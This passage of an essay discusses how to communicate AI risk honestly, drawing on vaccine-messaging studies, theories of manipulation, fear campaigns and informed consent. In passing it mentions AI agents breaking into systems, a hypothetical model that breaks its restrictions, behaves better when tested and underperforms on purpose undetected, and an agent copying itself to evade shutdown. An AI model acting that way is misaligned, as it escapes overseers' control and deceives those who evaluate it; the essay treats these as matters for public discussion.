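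In a second experiment, about a new nuclear power plant, people trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive message supported nuclear power more strongly. An official who chose between the messages by polling support for nuclear power would therefore pick the one that readers trusted less.

The balanced texts followed all five rules at once, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of admitting that evidence is weak. Kerr and colleagues summarise earlier research on that effect, and the results are mixed. People reasonably trust a claim less if it is labelled as coming from low-quality research. But when scientists describe the limits of their own work in news reports, their credibility sometimes rises and sometimes doesn't change.

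### When the truth puts people off

The hardest case for candour is when the facts are bad for the speaker's cause. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) studied this case through experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared vague messages about a vaccine with specific ones that disclosed either good or bad features.

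Specific bad news made people less willing to accept the vaccine, but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance, which might tempt a health minister who needs people vaccinated by winter, did not increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* claims that vagueness lowers acceptance, but in their own summary the researchers claim only that it did not raise it.

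Michael Bang Petersen, who led the project, argues that hesitancy caused by honest bad news is "reason-based". Someone who hesitates because of a side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000 can still listen to a doctor who explains why the disease is more dangerous, whereas someone who suspects a cover-up has little reason to.

Candour doesn't always reduce acceptance. In the first experiment in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* (Kerr, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), some of the 2,097 British participants read results from a real vaccine trial, including that about 90% of vaccinated people had pain at the injection site, compared with 19% of those who got a placebo. Reading the results made no significant difference to whether people intended to get vaccinated. Kerr and colleagues also pointed out that Petersen's study, then available only in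 an early version, used a fictional vaccine and had no group that read nothing. Candid authorities were trusted more than vague ones in that study, but without such a group, it is hard to tell whether candour raised trust or vagueness lowered it.

The harm from false certainty may appear only when the facts change. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave 328 British adults either a certain or an uncertain government announcement about how well vaccines worked, then gave everyone conflicting information. Those who had heard the certain version lost more of their willingness to get vaccinated, by 0.34 standard deviations, and more of their trust in the government. The study is small, but the pattern resembles what happened in Britain after officials spent years assuring the public that beef was safe.

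### What people say changed their minds

Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 763 people in Germany who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that what politicians and scientists told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, while 12% said it had made them more open-minded. Of those who had become more sceptical, 91% called the communication incomprehensible. Among people who thought information had been missing, the most common main complaint was a lack of detailed figures on side effects.

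These answers show what people believe influenced them, which may differ from what actually did. A woman who turned against vaccines after her brother fell ill might still blame politicians if a questionnaire asks her about them. Another result from the survey is also a reason for caution about the complaints: when participants ranked four messages by how trustworthy they seemed, 28% ranked the one with full figures on benefits and harms first, and 29% ranked the one that mentioned only the vaccine's 90% effectiveness first. People may sincerely ask for more information without finding a message more trustworthy when it includes that information.

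### Doubt where there is little

Admitting uncertainty is candid only when the uncertainty exists. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced a statement on its website that vaccines do not cause autism with text that stressed uncertainty about a link. In an experiment described by LISAvienna, people who read the new text thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the health authority behind it less, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026). Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, a researcher at the university, said that stressing uncertainty despite a broad consensus can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence".

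A speaker can mislead people about AI in the same way. Experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An official who called both "contested" would make a documented event sound like a theory.

### Applying the results to AI

None of these experiments used a message about AI risk, so any lesson for AI is an inference. The safest inference is that giving a range with a central figure is better than saying "there is some uncertainty". This held for economic statistics and a frightening disease, on contested and uncontested topics, and at least once for a forecast.

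But a statistical agency gets its range from a survey, using a method that other statisticians can check. Printing only "2% to 15%" for an AI catastrophe would make a judgment look like an official statistic. The communicator also has to explain in words that the evidence is weak and that experts disagree, and the experiments give much less guidance on how to do this. A specific reason, such as "no such event has happened yet", may do less harm than a vague sentence because the reader learns why the number is uncertain, but this would need to be tested.

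The trade-off that Petersen and colleagues found is harder to apply to AI risk. Someone who hears about a vaccine's side effects can refuse the injection, and may trust the authority more because it helped them choose. A person who hears that an AI system might escape its developer has no similar choice, so candour could leave them worried and no better able to protect themselves. Some might still be grateful for the truth, and others might resent hearing it from a company that is going ahead anyway.

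"Acceptance" also means something different for AI. It might mean using a chatbot, tolerating a new data centre, or letting companies train more powerful models. Candour about severe risks could reduce all of these. A government that wants AI investment would see this as a drawback, but if the danger is serious, less acceptance may be the right response. Health authorities had a better reason to want people to accept vaccination, because they had strong evidence that it would save lives.

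The results for doubters are mildly encouraging, since much of the public already distrusts AI companies. But the British participants doubted a vaccine and read texts from an unnamed source. People who distrust a particular company might take its admission of uncertainty as an excuse. An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this by giving different groups the same risk estimate from a named AI company, either alone or with a range, a vague caveat, or an explanation of why experts disagree.

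### The case against openness

Experts might owe the public candour even if it sometimes reduces trust. The philosopher Stephen John disagrees. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he argues from the example of climate science that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent.

In *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, Moore (2018) sets out the reasoning before criticising it. When you accept what a scientist tells you, you assume that a claim is worth believing if it meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for their claims to meet those standards. Most people who reject climate science accept the first assumption and doubt the second.

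John worries that many people judge scientific institutions against an idealised picture of how science works. In 2009, just before a climate summit, emails between climate scientists became public. One described using a "trick" to "hide the decline", and others discussed keeping papers out of a major report. Closer inspection found nothing like fraud, but people who saw how scientists really talk to one another took it for misconduct, and some rejected sound conclusions as a result. John therefore thinks that scientists may do better to lead the public towards well-founded beliefs, even if this involves hiding complications or sounding more precise than the evidence allows. Moore calls this "well-leading", the benevolent opposite of misleading. But John thinks scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking", which presumably means, by analogy with wishful thinking, letting what they want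 to be true determine what they tell people.

The emails are an example of openness leading people to a false conclusion, and AI companies could face the same problem. Suppose a company published thousands of pages of raw test records, including one in which a model plans to kill its operators because a researcher had told it to play a murderer. That excerpt would spread worldwide within hours, probably without the researcher's instruction.

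Moore replies that well-leading works only in secret, because people who announce that they are hiding doubts for the audience's own good won't be believed. It also works only on people who already trust the speaker. The American health adviser Anthony Fauci faced the first problem during the pandemic. According to Wegwarth and colleagues, he first suggested that 60–70% of people would need to be vaccinated for herd immunity, then raised the figure in steps to 85%. He later explained that his earlier figures had partly reflected what he thought the public would accept. This gave people good reason to wonder which of his other figures he had adjusted.

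Moore also objects that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on others, such as journalists, campaigners or a parliamentary inquiry, to look more closely. After the climate emails came out, a committee of British MPs investigated, although its members were not climate scientists. AIDS activists, who were also outsiders, challenged how researchers ran clinical trials, and Moore thinks such criticism can improve the science even when the critics begin with an inaccurate picture of it. This suggests that instead of keeping the imaginary test records secret, the company would do better to give them to independent evaluators who understand them and can publish what they find.

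Other writers defend openness more directly. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall rejects John's position, which Kelsall takes to permit even lying to sustain trust in science. Brown and colleagues argue that medicine should start from a presumption of openness about its own weak evidence. They cite a review of 363 papers that re-examined new medical practices. In 40% of the papers, the new practice was found to be no better than the old one. Patients who trusted all those practices trusted too much, and hiding the doubts would have prolonged that mistake.

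*Lying increases trust in science* accepts part of John's diagnosis. It argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, which seems to conflict with what Petersen and colleagues found. But its proposed remedy is to teach people that science is fallible, so that they stop seeing every admitted mistake as a scandal.

John's argument is much weaker for AI risk than for climate change. Climate scientists agree on the main conclusions, so communicators have a well-founded belief to lead people towards. Experts on AI risk have no such agreement, and a speaker who hid the disagreement would only be promoting one side. People also have better grounds to doubt the institutions, because AI companies sell the models whose risks they assess, so an outsider can suspect a sales pitch without misunderstanding how science works.

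### Rewriting an evasive statement

Imagine that an AI company publishes this statement about a new model:

> "Our model has been thoroughly tested, and there is no evidence that it poses a catastrophic risk. No technology is entirely without risk, but we take safety extremely seriously and work with leading experts. The public can have full confidence in our approach."

The company might be able to defend every sentence, but a reader learns almost nothing. Here is a candid version, with invented facts:

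> "We tested this model for four weeks. In 2,000 trial tasks, it broke its restrictions three times. It can sometimes tell when we are testing it, so it may behave worse in real use. Our safety staff think there is about a 1% chance that, within five years, it will contribute to a catastrophe that kills more than a million people. Their estimates range from 0.1% to 4%. These are judgments, because no such catastrophe has happened. Outside experts disagree with us and with each other, mainly about whether AI will improve slowly enough for people to catch its failures. We have blocked the model from changing its own permissions, but we don't know if this would stop a more capable one. An outside evaluator, who can publish without our approval, will report on 1 March. You can't avoid this risk by refusing to use our product, but you can read the report and tell your representative whether you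 think we should be allowed to continue."

The changes have different purposes:

- "Thoroughly tested" gives way to the length of the test and a count of failures, so that readers can decide for themselves whether it was thorough.
- "No evidence" disappears, and the new version admits the test's main weakness next to the result it affects.
- "No technology is entirely without risk" would be equally true of a toaster. The company now defines the catastrophe and gives a central figure, a range and a period. It also points out that the range is wide, since readers may not notice this unaided.
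- The sentence about judgments tells readers that the range does not come from measurement.
- "Leading experts" suggested that the experts agreed with the company. The rewrite reports the disagreement and its main cause.
- "We take safety extremely seriously" describes a feeling that nobody can check. A blocked permission and a dated report from an independent evaluator are things that outsiders can verify, and the company admits that the block might fail.
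- The last sentence no longer tells people how to feel. It admits that they can't protect themselves individually and mentions the little they can do.

The candid version is about four times as long, and many people would stop reading after two sentences. The company could put a shorter version at the top for them: "Our new model sometimes breaks its rules. We think there is about a 1% chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe within five years, but our estimates run from 0.1% to 4%, and nobody has a reliable way to check them."

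## When shaping public emotion is manipulation

A company that publishes its test results and lets people react as they like is informing them, but many communicators want a particular reaction. A campaigner might choose a frightening film because frightened people sign petitions, and an investor might choose a cheerful advertisement because hopeful people buy. Whether they are manipulating their audience depends partly on whether emotion helps or hinders people's judgment of a risk.

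### Does emotion distort judgement or inform it?

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong feelings often make people focus too much on how bad an outcome would be and too little on how likely it is. His best evidence is an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a $20 penalty or a painful but not dangerous electric shock. For the penalty, the median answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. If people paid in proportion to the odds, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock would pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance.

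Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173% when he described the cancer plainly, but by only 81% when he described it gruesomely. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence than the shock experiment. Hope, like fear, can make people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein quotes a shop manager who was playing a lottery with odds of 1 in 76 million: "It's just a number. I'll win."

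In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that feelings such as sympathy, indignation and fear can help people notice things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed agreed to the risk and who gains from it. For example, one factory might expose 1,000 workers to a 1% chance of death, where the workers know the danger and earn extra for it. Another might expose 1,000 people to the same risk by secretly dumping waste beside a school. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, but most people would be much angrier about the second factory, and they would be right. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead and that people should reflect on them.

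Sunstein agrees that people reasonably care about fairness, but doubts that this explains most disagreements between experts and the public. He cites research comparing nuclear waste with radon, in which outrage about the waste affected people's sense of threat almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Roeser could reply that these people were partly responding to the fact that somebody had created the nuclear waste, whereas radon occurs naturally.

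Both of them could be right about AI. Anger is reasonable when a company endangers people without their consent, but the strength of that anger isn't evidence of whether the danger is 5% or 0.005%. Sunstein also makes an exception for cases where people can't assign probabilities at all, and says they might then do well to focus on the worst case. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are so unreliable that the case of AI comes close to this exception.

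Sunstein accepts that officials may appeal to emotion. If a danger is genuine and people are ignoring it, he advises governments to stress the worst case instead of the statistics. If a danger is tiny, they may do better to change the subject, as President Bush did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 when he presented flying as patriotic. In the later *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he again recommends vivid reminders as a cure for neglect. This advice uses the weakness he describes. It also relies on somebody deciding correctly which dangers are genuine, and experts disagree about whether AI is one of them.

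### Jonas on doom and bliss

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that we have a duty to imagine the distant effects of our technology and try to feel a fear that fits them, because we often learn what we value only when we see it under threat. When forecasts conflict, he wanted people to give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss.

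Jonas's main reason was that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, because it belongs to everyone, including people not yet born. He also thought that large technological projects gather momentum, which makes mistakes hard to correct. Extinction is permanent, so avoiding it matters more than reaching a paradise we can live without. On his view, we should reject a technology with a 60% chance of curing most diseases if it also has a 5% chance of causing extinction.

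The usual objection is that this rule would block beneficial change, because a determined pessimist can imagine almost any invention causing a catastrophe. Jonas can partly answer this, because his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole and allows great risks to prevent a greater evil. But suppose AI might escape human control, and might also produce a vaccine against a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Both developing AI and holding back could then end in catastrophe, so we can't decide using the rule alone and have to ask how likely each outcome is.

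Jonas's rule is about making decisions, so it doesn't justify exaggerating risks to the public. An official can refuse to accept a 5% chance of extinction and still report it as 5%. Jonas himself was less strict about honesty, and wondered whether politicians might one day have to disguise fear as hope to get people to accept sacrifices.

### Three accounts, four messages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups:

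- Manipulation bypasses reason. It changes what people do without engaging their ability to weigh reasons, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. A popular version defines it as hidden influence.
- Manipulation is trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or a bad reason that looks like a good one. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello.
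- Manipulation is pressure. A doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug is neither persuading nor forcing her.

Each account has trouble with some examples. A teenager who nags for a phone can seem manipulative without hiding anything. Graphic warnings about smoking work largely on feelings, but they don't seem obviously manipulative. Most philosophers who write about pressure consider it only one kind of manipulation, so a message can be manipulative without pressuring anyone.

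We can compare the accounts by applying them to four messages about AI:

- A frightening scenario. A short film shows an AI agent copying itself to outside computers while engineers fail to switch it off. It ends with the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and a line saying that experts disagree.
- A soothing statement. A company announces that its model "passed every safety test". It knows that the model can sometimes underperform on purpose without being detected, and leaves this out.
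- A vivid story. A mother truthfully describes how her teenage son died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Assume that such deaths are very rare, which the story doesn't mention.
- A hopeful advertisement. The venture capital firm a16z has published a text that would serve well as one. It promises that "infinitely patient and sympathetic AI will make the world warmer and nicer", and calls the spread of AI a moral obligation to our children.

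| Message | Does it bypass reason? | Is it trickery? | Is it pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening scenario | Only if every appeal to feeling does | No, if the fear fits the danger | No |
| Soothing statement | Yes, if hidden influence counts | Yes | No |
| Vivid story | Probably, since few viewers notice its effect on their sense of the odds | Yes, if it is meant to make a rare harm seem common | Slightly, if it makes parents feel guilty |
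| Hopeful advertisement | Only if every appeal to feeling does | Unclear, because theorists disagree about sincere mistakes | Slightly, through the talk of obligation |

The pressure account gives no reason to object to the soothing statement, which is probably the worst of the four. But it does cover a problem with the advertisement that the other accounts don't. A parent who has doubts about AI might feel guilty about failing an "obligation" to her children, even if she believes nothing false.

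The film is harder to judge than the table suggests. Sunstein's research implies that some viewers will remember the helpless engineers and forget the 5%. Several philosophers think manipulation means deliberately making someone's reasoning worse. On that view, the same film could be manipulative or not, depending on whether the filmmaker counted on viewers to ignore the 5% or hoped they would notice it.

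Theorists who see manipulation as trickery disagree about sincere mistakes. Some say manipulators must think the belief or emotion they encourage is faulty, which would clear an investor who sincerely believes in the warmer, nicer world. Others say it only has to be faulty in fact. The same disagreement applies to someone who sincerely but wrongly predicts doom. The political theorist Keith Dowding thinks persuaders in a democracy shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. His rule would allow a terrified researcher to make the film, but not an advertising agency that felt nothing about AI.

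Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that the trickery account "fails where it matters most". In a 2022 account described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that manipulators use a method without caring whether it shows people good reasons. This fits modern campaigns well. A team might test 18 slogans and use whichever gets the most signatures without asking why it won. On Klenk's view, the team's indifference makes this manipulation, whether the winning slogan contains a good argument or merely a lucky choice of words.

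Communicators can't avoid influencing people, and they sometimes say so in their defense, but this doesn't excuse manipulation. A surgeon must mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and any message about AI will affect someone's mood. The encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still have no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview.

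Manipulation can sometimes be justified. Most people would forgive an interrogator who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. The justification is weaker for a campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone, though she might think she is in the same position. The interrogator knows there is a bomb, while the campaigner's estimate is disputed and she would be manipulating people who have done nothing wrong. An investor who was sure that AI would cure cancer could use the same excuse to manipulate the public.

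### Lessons from fear campaigns in public health

For decades, public health experts have argued about whether campaigns should frighten people. Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild defend the practice, with limits, in *Means, Ends and the Ethics of Fear-Based Public Health Campaigns* (2016). Gerard Hastings, Martine Stead and John Webb criticise it in *Fear Appeals in Social Marketing* (2004).

The main argument for using fear is that it can benefit people. Bayer and Fairchild think public health should put the wellbeing of the population first, so if a gruesome advertisement gets people to stop smoking, the benefits may outweigh the distress it causes. This argument is weaker for AI because nobody knows how much a particular AI law would reduce the risk of catastrophe, whereas giving up cigarettes certainly reduces a smoker's risk of cancer.

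Critics object that fear overrides people's autonomy by pushing them towards a choice someone else has made. But Bayer and Fairchild point out that some of the first bioethicists to consider the question thought fear could increase autonomy. A smoker who knows the statistics but has never pictured a life of struggling for breath may not really understand what he is choosing. The same could be true of a voter who has heard the words "loss of control" but has no idea what they would mean in practice.

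Frightening messages can also stigmatise people. In 2010, New York City ran a television advertisement warning that HIV could lead to brittle bones, dementia and cancer. Gay health groups objected that it made people with HIV look frightening, while the AIDS activist Larry Kramer defended it as honest. A warning about an escaped AI system stigmatises hardly anyone, but a story about a death linked to a chatbot might lead viewers to blame the parents or look down on lonely people who talk to chatbots.

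Hastings and his co-authors also argue that fear campaigns can leave the people most at risk with lasting anxiety, and that they widen inequality because better-off people find it easier to act on the advice. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than others, and 60% of students feared they would struggle to find work. A campaign about job losses would therefore frighten many people who are already anxious and have little power over AI companies. Bayer and Fairchild accept that officials must consider such burdens. Campaigners could reduce them by aiming their most frightening material at legislators, who can do more about the danger.

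### Plain speech, or jobs and children

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to say so. Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that they should state their real beliefs "loudly and often". He thinks a speaker who seems embarrassed about the idea of extinction teaches listeners to dismiss it. He describes a dinner where the boldest warning his companions gave an elected official was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

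Soares also thinks that watered-down messages sound dishonest. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who helped draft it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that the bill was too mild, because people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

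His other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to comment on it before publication, and five praised it strongly. This suggests that some serious people will listen to plain talk of extinction, but the sample is small, and most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment. Soares also distinguishes courageous content from an arrogant tone, which he accepts can cause a backlash.

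Trippenbach and colleagues disagree about the public, suggesting that much of it may be unable to engage with warnings of extinction at all. This claim goes well beyond what their message test can show. They would instead use concern about jobs and children to build "policy demand". A campaign about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this with the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda.

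Both sides could be right about their own audiences, because Soares's evidence comes mostly from officials and prominent people, while Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed ordinary Americans. Their ethical disagreement is harder to resolve. If a father signs a petition to protect children from chatbots, and later learns that its organisers mainly wanted to stop AI from destroying humanity, did they deceive him?

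The best defence is that he got what he asked for. The harm to children is real, the law he supported would reduce it, and people often support the same law for different reasons. A doctor and a cyclist can both campaign for cleaner air without sharing their motives. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their strategy and put a summary of it on a think tank's public website. They want campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules, which would disclose at least part of the aim.

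This is a good defence as long as the organisers also care about children, the law really protects them, and the organisers would not trade away those protections for stronger audits of frontier models. It is still incomplete, because few people who see a petition will have read the strategy behind it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy many parents but do little to prevent catastrophe.

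Their plan may have a bigger problem than concealment. They recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They say vivid stories of present harms are useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice knows the audience will probably overestimate the danger, and relies on that. On the trickery account, this is manipulation even if the story is entirely true.

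### Clark's appropriate fear

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a third approach, in which experts admit their fear and then listen. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls that as a child he saw frightening shapes in the dark, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes. When we turn on the light with AI, he says, we find "a real and mysterious creature". He is optimistic about how far the technology will go and deeply afraid, partly because AI systems have started to help build their successors.

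Clark agrees with Soares that people should say what worries them, but he wants experts to spend less time trying to convert the public to their own scenarios. A relative who taught in a school once told him about a nightmare in which she was stuck behind a robot car and couldn't get it to move. He thinks companies should listen to such fears, as well as to labour groups and religious leaders, and let what they hear determine what they disclose. He thinks people who are anxious about jobs should force AI companies to share economic data, and those anxious about misaligned AI should force the companies to publish details about that.

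This proposal treats people's emotions as a source of questions, which Roeser would probably like. But people can't ask about a danger they have never heard of, so listening to them can't replace warning them. Anthropic could also publish much of this information without being forced to.

Clark's imagery is harder to defend than his proposal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. Clark tells his listeners that they are "guaranteed to lose" if they don't believe in the creature. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, but "creature" suggests a living thing with a will of its own. He also gives no probability that would help anyone decide how much fear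 is appropriate.

### Conditions for raising fear or hope

These arguments suggest four conditions for a message that is meant to change how people feel about AI:

1. It is true, and so is what the audience will predictably conclude from it.
2. The emotion it arouses is in proportion to the evidence.
3. The communicator is open about what they want.
4. The audience can do something about the danger.

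The soothing statement fails the test of truth because listeners will conclude that the company knows of no serious problem. The mother's story fails on proportion, but adding a sentence on how rare such deaths are would largely fix it. The film could pass if it gave the 5% enough time on screen, named the group behind it and told viewers which bill to support. The a16z text calls AI "far from a risk that we should fear", which is out of proportion to the evidence, since many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

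It is hard to judge how much fear is proportionate to the risk when some experts put it near zero and others near 100%. Speakers can still say whose estimate they are relying on and how it compares with others. For example, Soares can tell people that he expects everyone to die if companies build superhuman AI, as long as he makes clear that most researchers in the 2023 survey gave much lower odds.

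Openness can't require campaigners to list every motive on a poster, but they could test whether leaving one out affects who signs their petition. Half of the visitors would see an extra sentence: "We also want these rules because we think AI could cause a catastrophe." If both groups signed at nearly the same rate, the organisers could show everyone the sentence and lose few signatures. If the sentence halved the rate, many of the people who signed the version without it would probably have refused if they had known about this motive.

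The condition about action should restrict only how hard a communicator tries to frighten people, and never what they are allowed to know. A doctor shouldn't hide a fatal illness from a patient just because there is no treatment, and a government shouldn't hide a danger from AI just because citizens can do little about it.

Even together, the four conditions don't rule out pressure. A group could email parents ten times a day with a true, proportionate and open message, link to a useful petition and add that only a bad parent would ignore it. Communicators also need to leave people free to disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Soares's essay, *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, thinks plain statements do this better than phrases such as "we can all agree", which assume the listener agrees. Soares's advice doesn't always leave that freedom. He suggests asking dismissive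 people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't. Expert opinion is evidence, but the question seems more likely to embarrass a sceptic than to inform one, and the sceptic could name eminent researchers who disagree, such as LeCun.

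## Informed consent when nobody can opt out

A sceptic who rejects every warning will still share the risk if companies go on building more powerful AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) uses a taxi ride to explain what is wrong with this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but the driver did ask. Häggström points out that Sam Altman had asked few if any of the world's eight billion people whether he might risk their lives by releasing a new model.

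Häggström accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody knows the odds for an AI model and its benefits could be far greater than saving five minutes. He still thinks Altman has a stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because many more lives are at stake.

The idea that people must agree to such risks owes much to medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, informed consent replaced an older belief that the doctor knows best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on people, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

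### What counts as informed consent

The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list five elements of informed consent that most writers accept: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. They think the list describes hospital rules better than it defines consent. A surgeon who needs an operation, for example, can give well-informed consent without anyone telling her anything. By their definition, a patient gives informed consent by intentionally authorising something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others.

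Someone who authorises an act uses their own right or power to let another person do it, and accepts some responsibility for what follows. A child who submits to a beating from a headteacher has gone along with it but hasn't authorised it, and the same is true of a patient who simply obeys the doctor.

Institutions also use the term in a second sense, in which consent counts if it follows the rules. Faden and Beauchamp describe a 19-year-old who, after careful thought, gives a kidney to her badly injured twin in a state where the legal age of consent to surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The opposite happens when a new chatbot user scrolls past 20 pages of terms and presses "I agree". The company may then have legally valid consent from someone who doesn't know what they agreed to.

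### The five conditions and a new AI model

Suppose a company plans to train a model far more capable than its current one. Rosa uses the company's chatbot to do her accounts, while her neighbour Tom has never used AI. Rosa runs some risks that Tom doesn't, such as a wrong tax return or a leak of her bank details. But if the new model helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped the company's control, both of them would be in danger.

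The company can tell Rosa most of what she needs to know about her own risks, such as how often the chatbot gets sums wrong. Nobody has comparable information about a catastrophe to give her or Tom. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats this as a general problem with new technology. Medical researchers usually know at least what kinds of harm to expect, whereas some risks of a new technology are unknown. Companies can also withhold what they do know. Anyone who decided in early September 2026 that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough did so without knowing about the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had discovered by 12 August.

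Reassurance does most damage to understanding. If a soothing announcement leaves out the weaknesses of the company's tests, Rosa may accept a risk she believes is close to zero. Alarm can also damage understanding by making people neglect the odds, as in the electric-shock experiment that Sunstein cites. After a terrifying film, Tom might oppose the project just as strongly at odds of one in a million as at one in ten. Campaigners might welcome his support, but Faden and Beauchamp hold informed refusal to the same standard of understanding as informed consent.

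Rosa can close her account, so her use of the chatbot is voluntary, at least at home. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, asks how anyone could meaningfully opt out of an AI system that their employer or a government office is testing, and adds that people may not know about the test. Tom could already be in this position if his local council uses the company's model to answer letters. Neither neighbour has a choice about the catastrophic risk. When people do get a choice, alarm can make it less free. A government that exaggerates a foreign rival's progress to frighten voters into accepting a dangerous project has manipulated them.

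Doctors assess competence to decide whose consent to ask for. A patient can be competent without knowing how to remove an appendix, just as Rosa and Tom can be without knowing how to train a neural network. *Experimental Publics* applies a 1920s American debate to generative AI. The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could judge complicated public questions, while the philosopher John Dewey thought experts govern badly unless they hear from the people who live with the results. Dewey's view seems stronger here, because whether to accept a 2% risk of disaster in return for faster cures depends partly on what people value, and engineers have no special knowledge of that.

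Authorisation is the hardest condition to meet. Rosa might read every system card and decide that the new model would be worth the risk for everyone, but she still couldn't give the company permission to endanger Tom, just as she couldn't sign for his operation. Even a company with a billion contented users would not have permission from anyone else. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* lists deciding in favour of a plan and authorising it as separate standard elements of consent, and AI is a good example of why they are separate.

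Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic released their systems without the public's consent and never asked for people's opinions. The second claim is overstated, because *Experimental Publics* describes many developers as cautiously accepting public feedback. But people who give feedback on how a model should behave haven't thereby consented to the building of the next one.

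### Why a veto for everyone fails

A surgeon can respect one patient's refusal of an operation and still treat the next patient, but nobody can exempt one person who refuses from a worldwide risk. This is the main difference between medicine and large engineering projects, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson concluded from it that informed consent doesn't transfer from individual patients to whole groups.

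Hansson's most important reason was that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have a say in what the options are. Tom might object to a general-purpose model and welcome one that only designed medicines, but a yes-or-no question about the first gives him no way to say so. A company also can't identify everyone it might affect, and even if it could, each of them would have a veto.

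A short calculation shows how powerful that veto would be. Suppose each person would agree to a project with probability 0.999, independently of everyone else. The chances that all of 1,000 people agree, and all of 10,000, are:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

A project that 999 people in 1,000 would accept has about a 37% chance of unanimous approval in a village of 1,000 people and about a 0.005% chance in a town of 10,000. For an even chance of unanimity among eight billion people, each person's chance of refusing could be only about 1 in 11.5 billion.

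Real people influence one another, so a town of 10,000 may be more likely to agree unanimously than this suggests. But among billions of people, somebody will always refuse, perhaps on principle or in the hope that the company will pay them to change their mind.

Häggström likewise thinks that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technical progress that made the world richer. He also cites Hansson's view that anything less shouldn't be called informed consent, because it gives individuals no right to opt out. If 51% of voters approve a project, the decision may be fair and binding, but the other 49% haven't consented in the way a patient consents to treatment. But Hansson thinks informed consent could work between a company and its individual customers or employees, which would cover Rosa's tax return.

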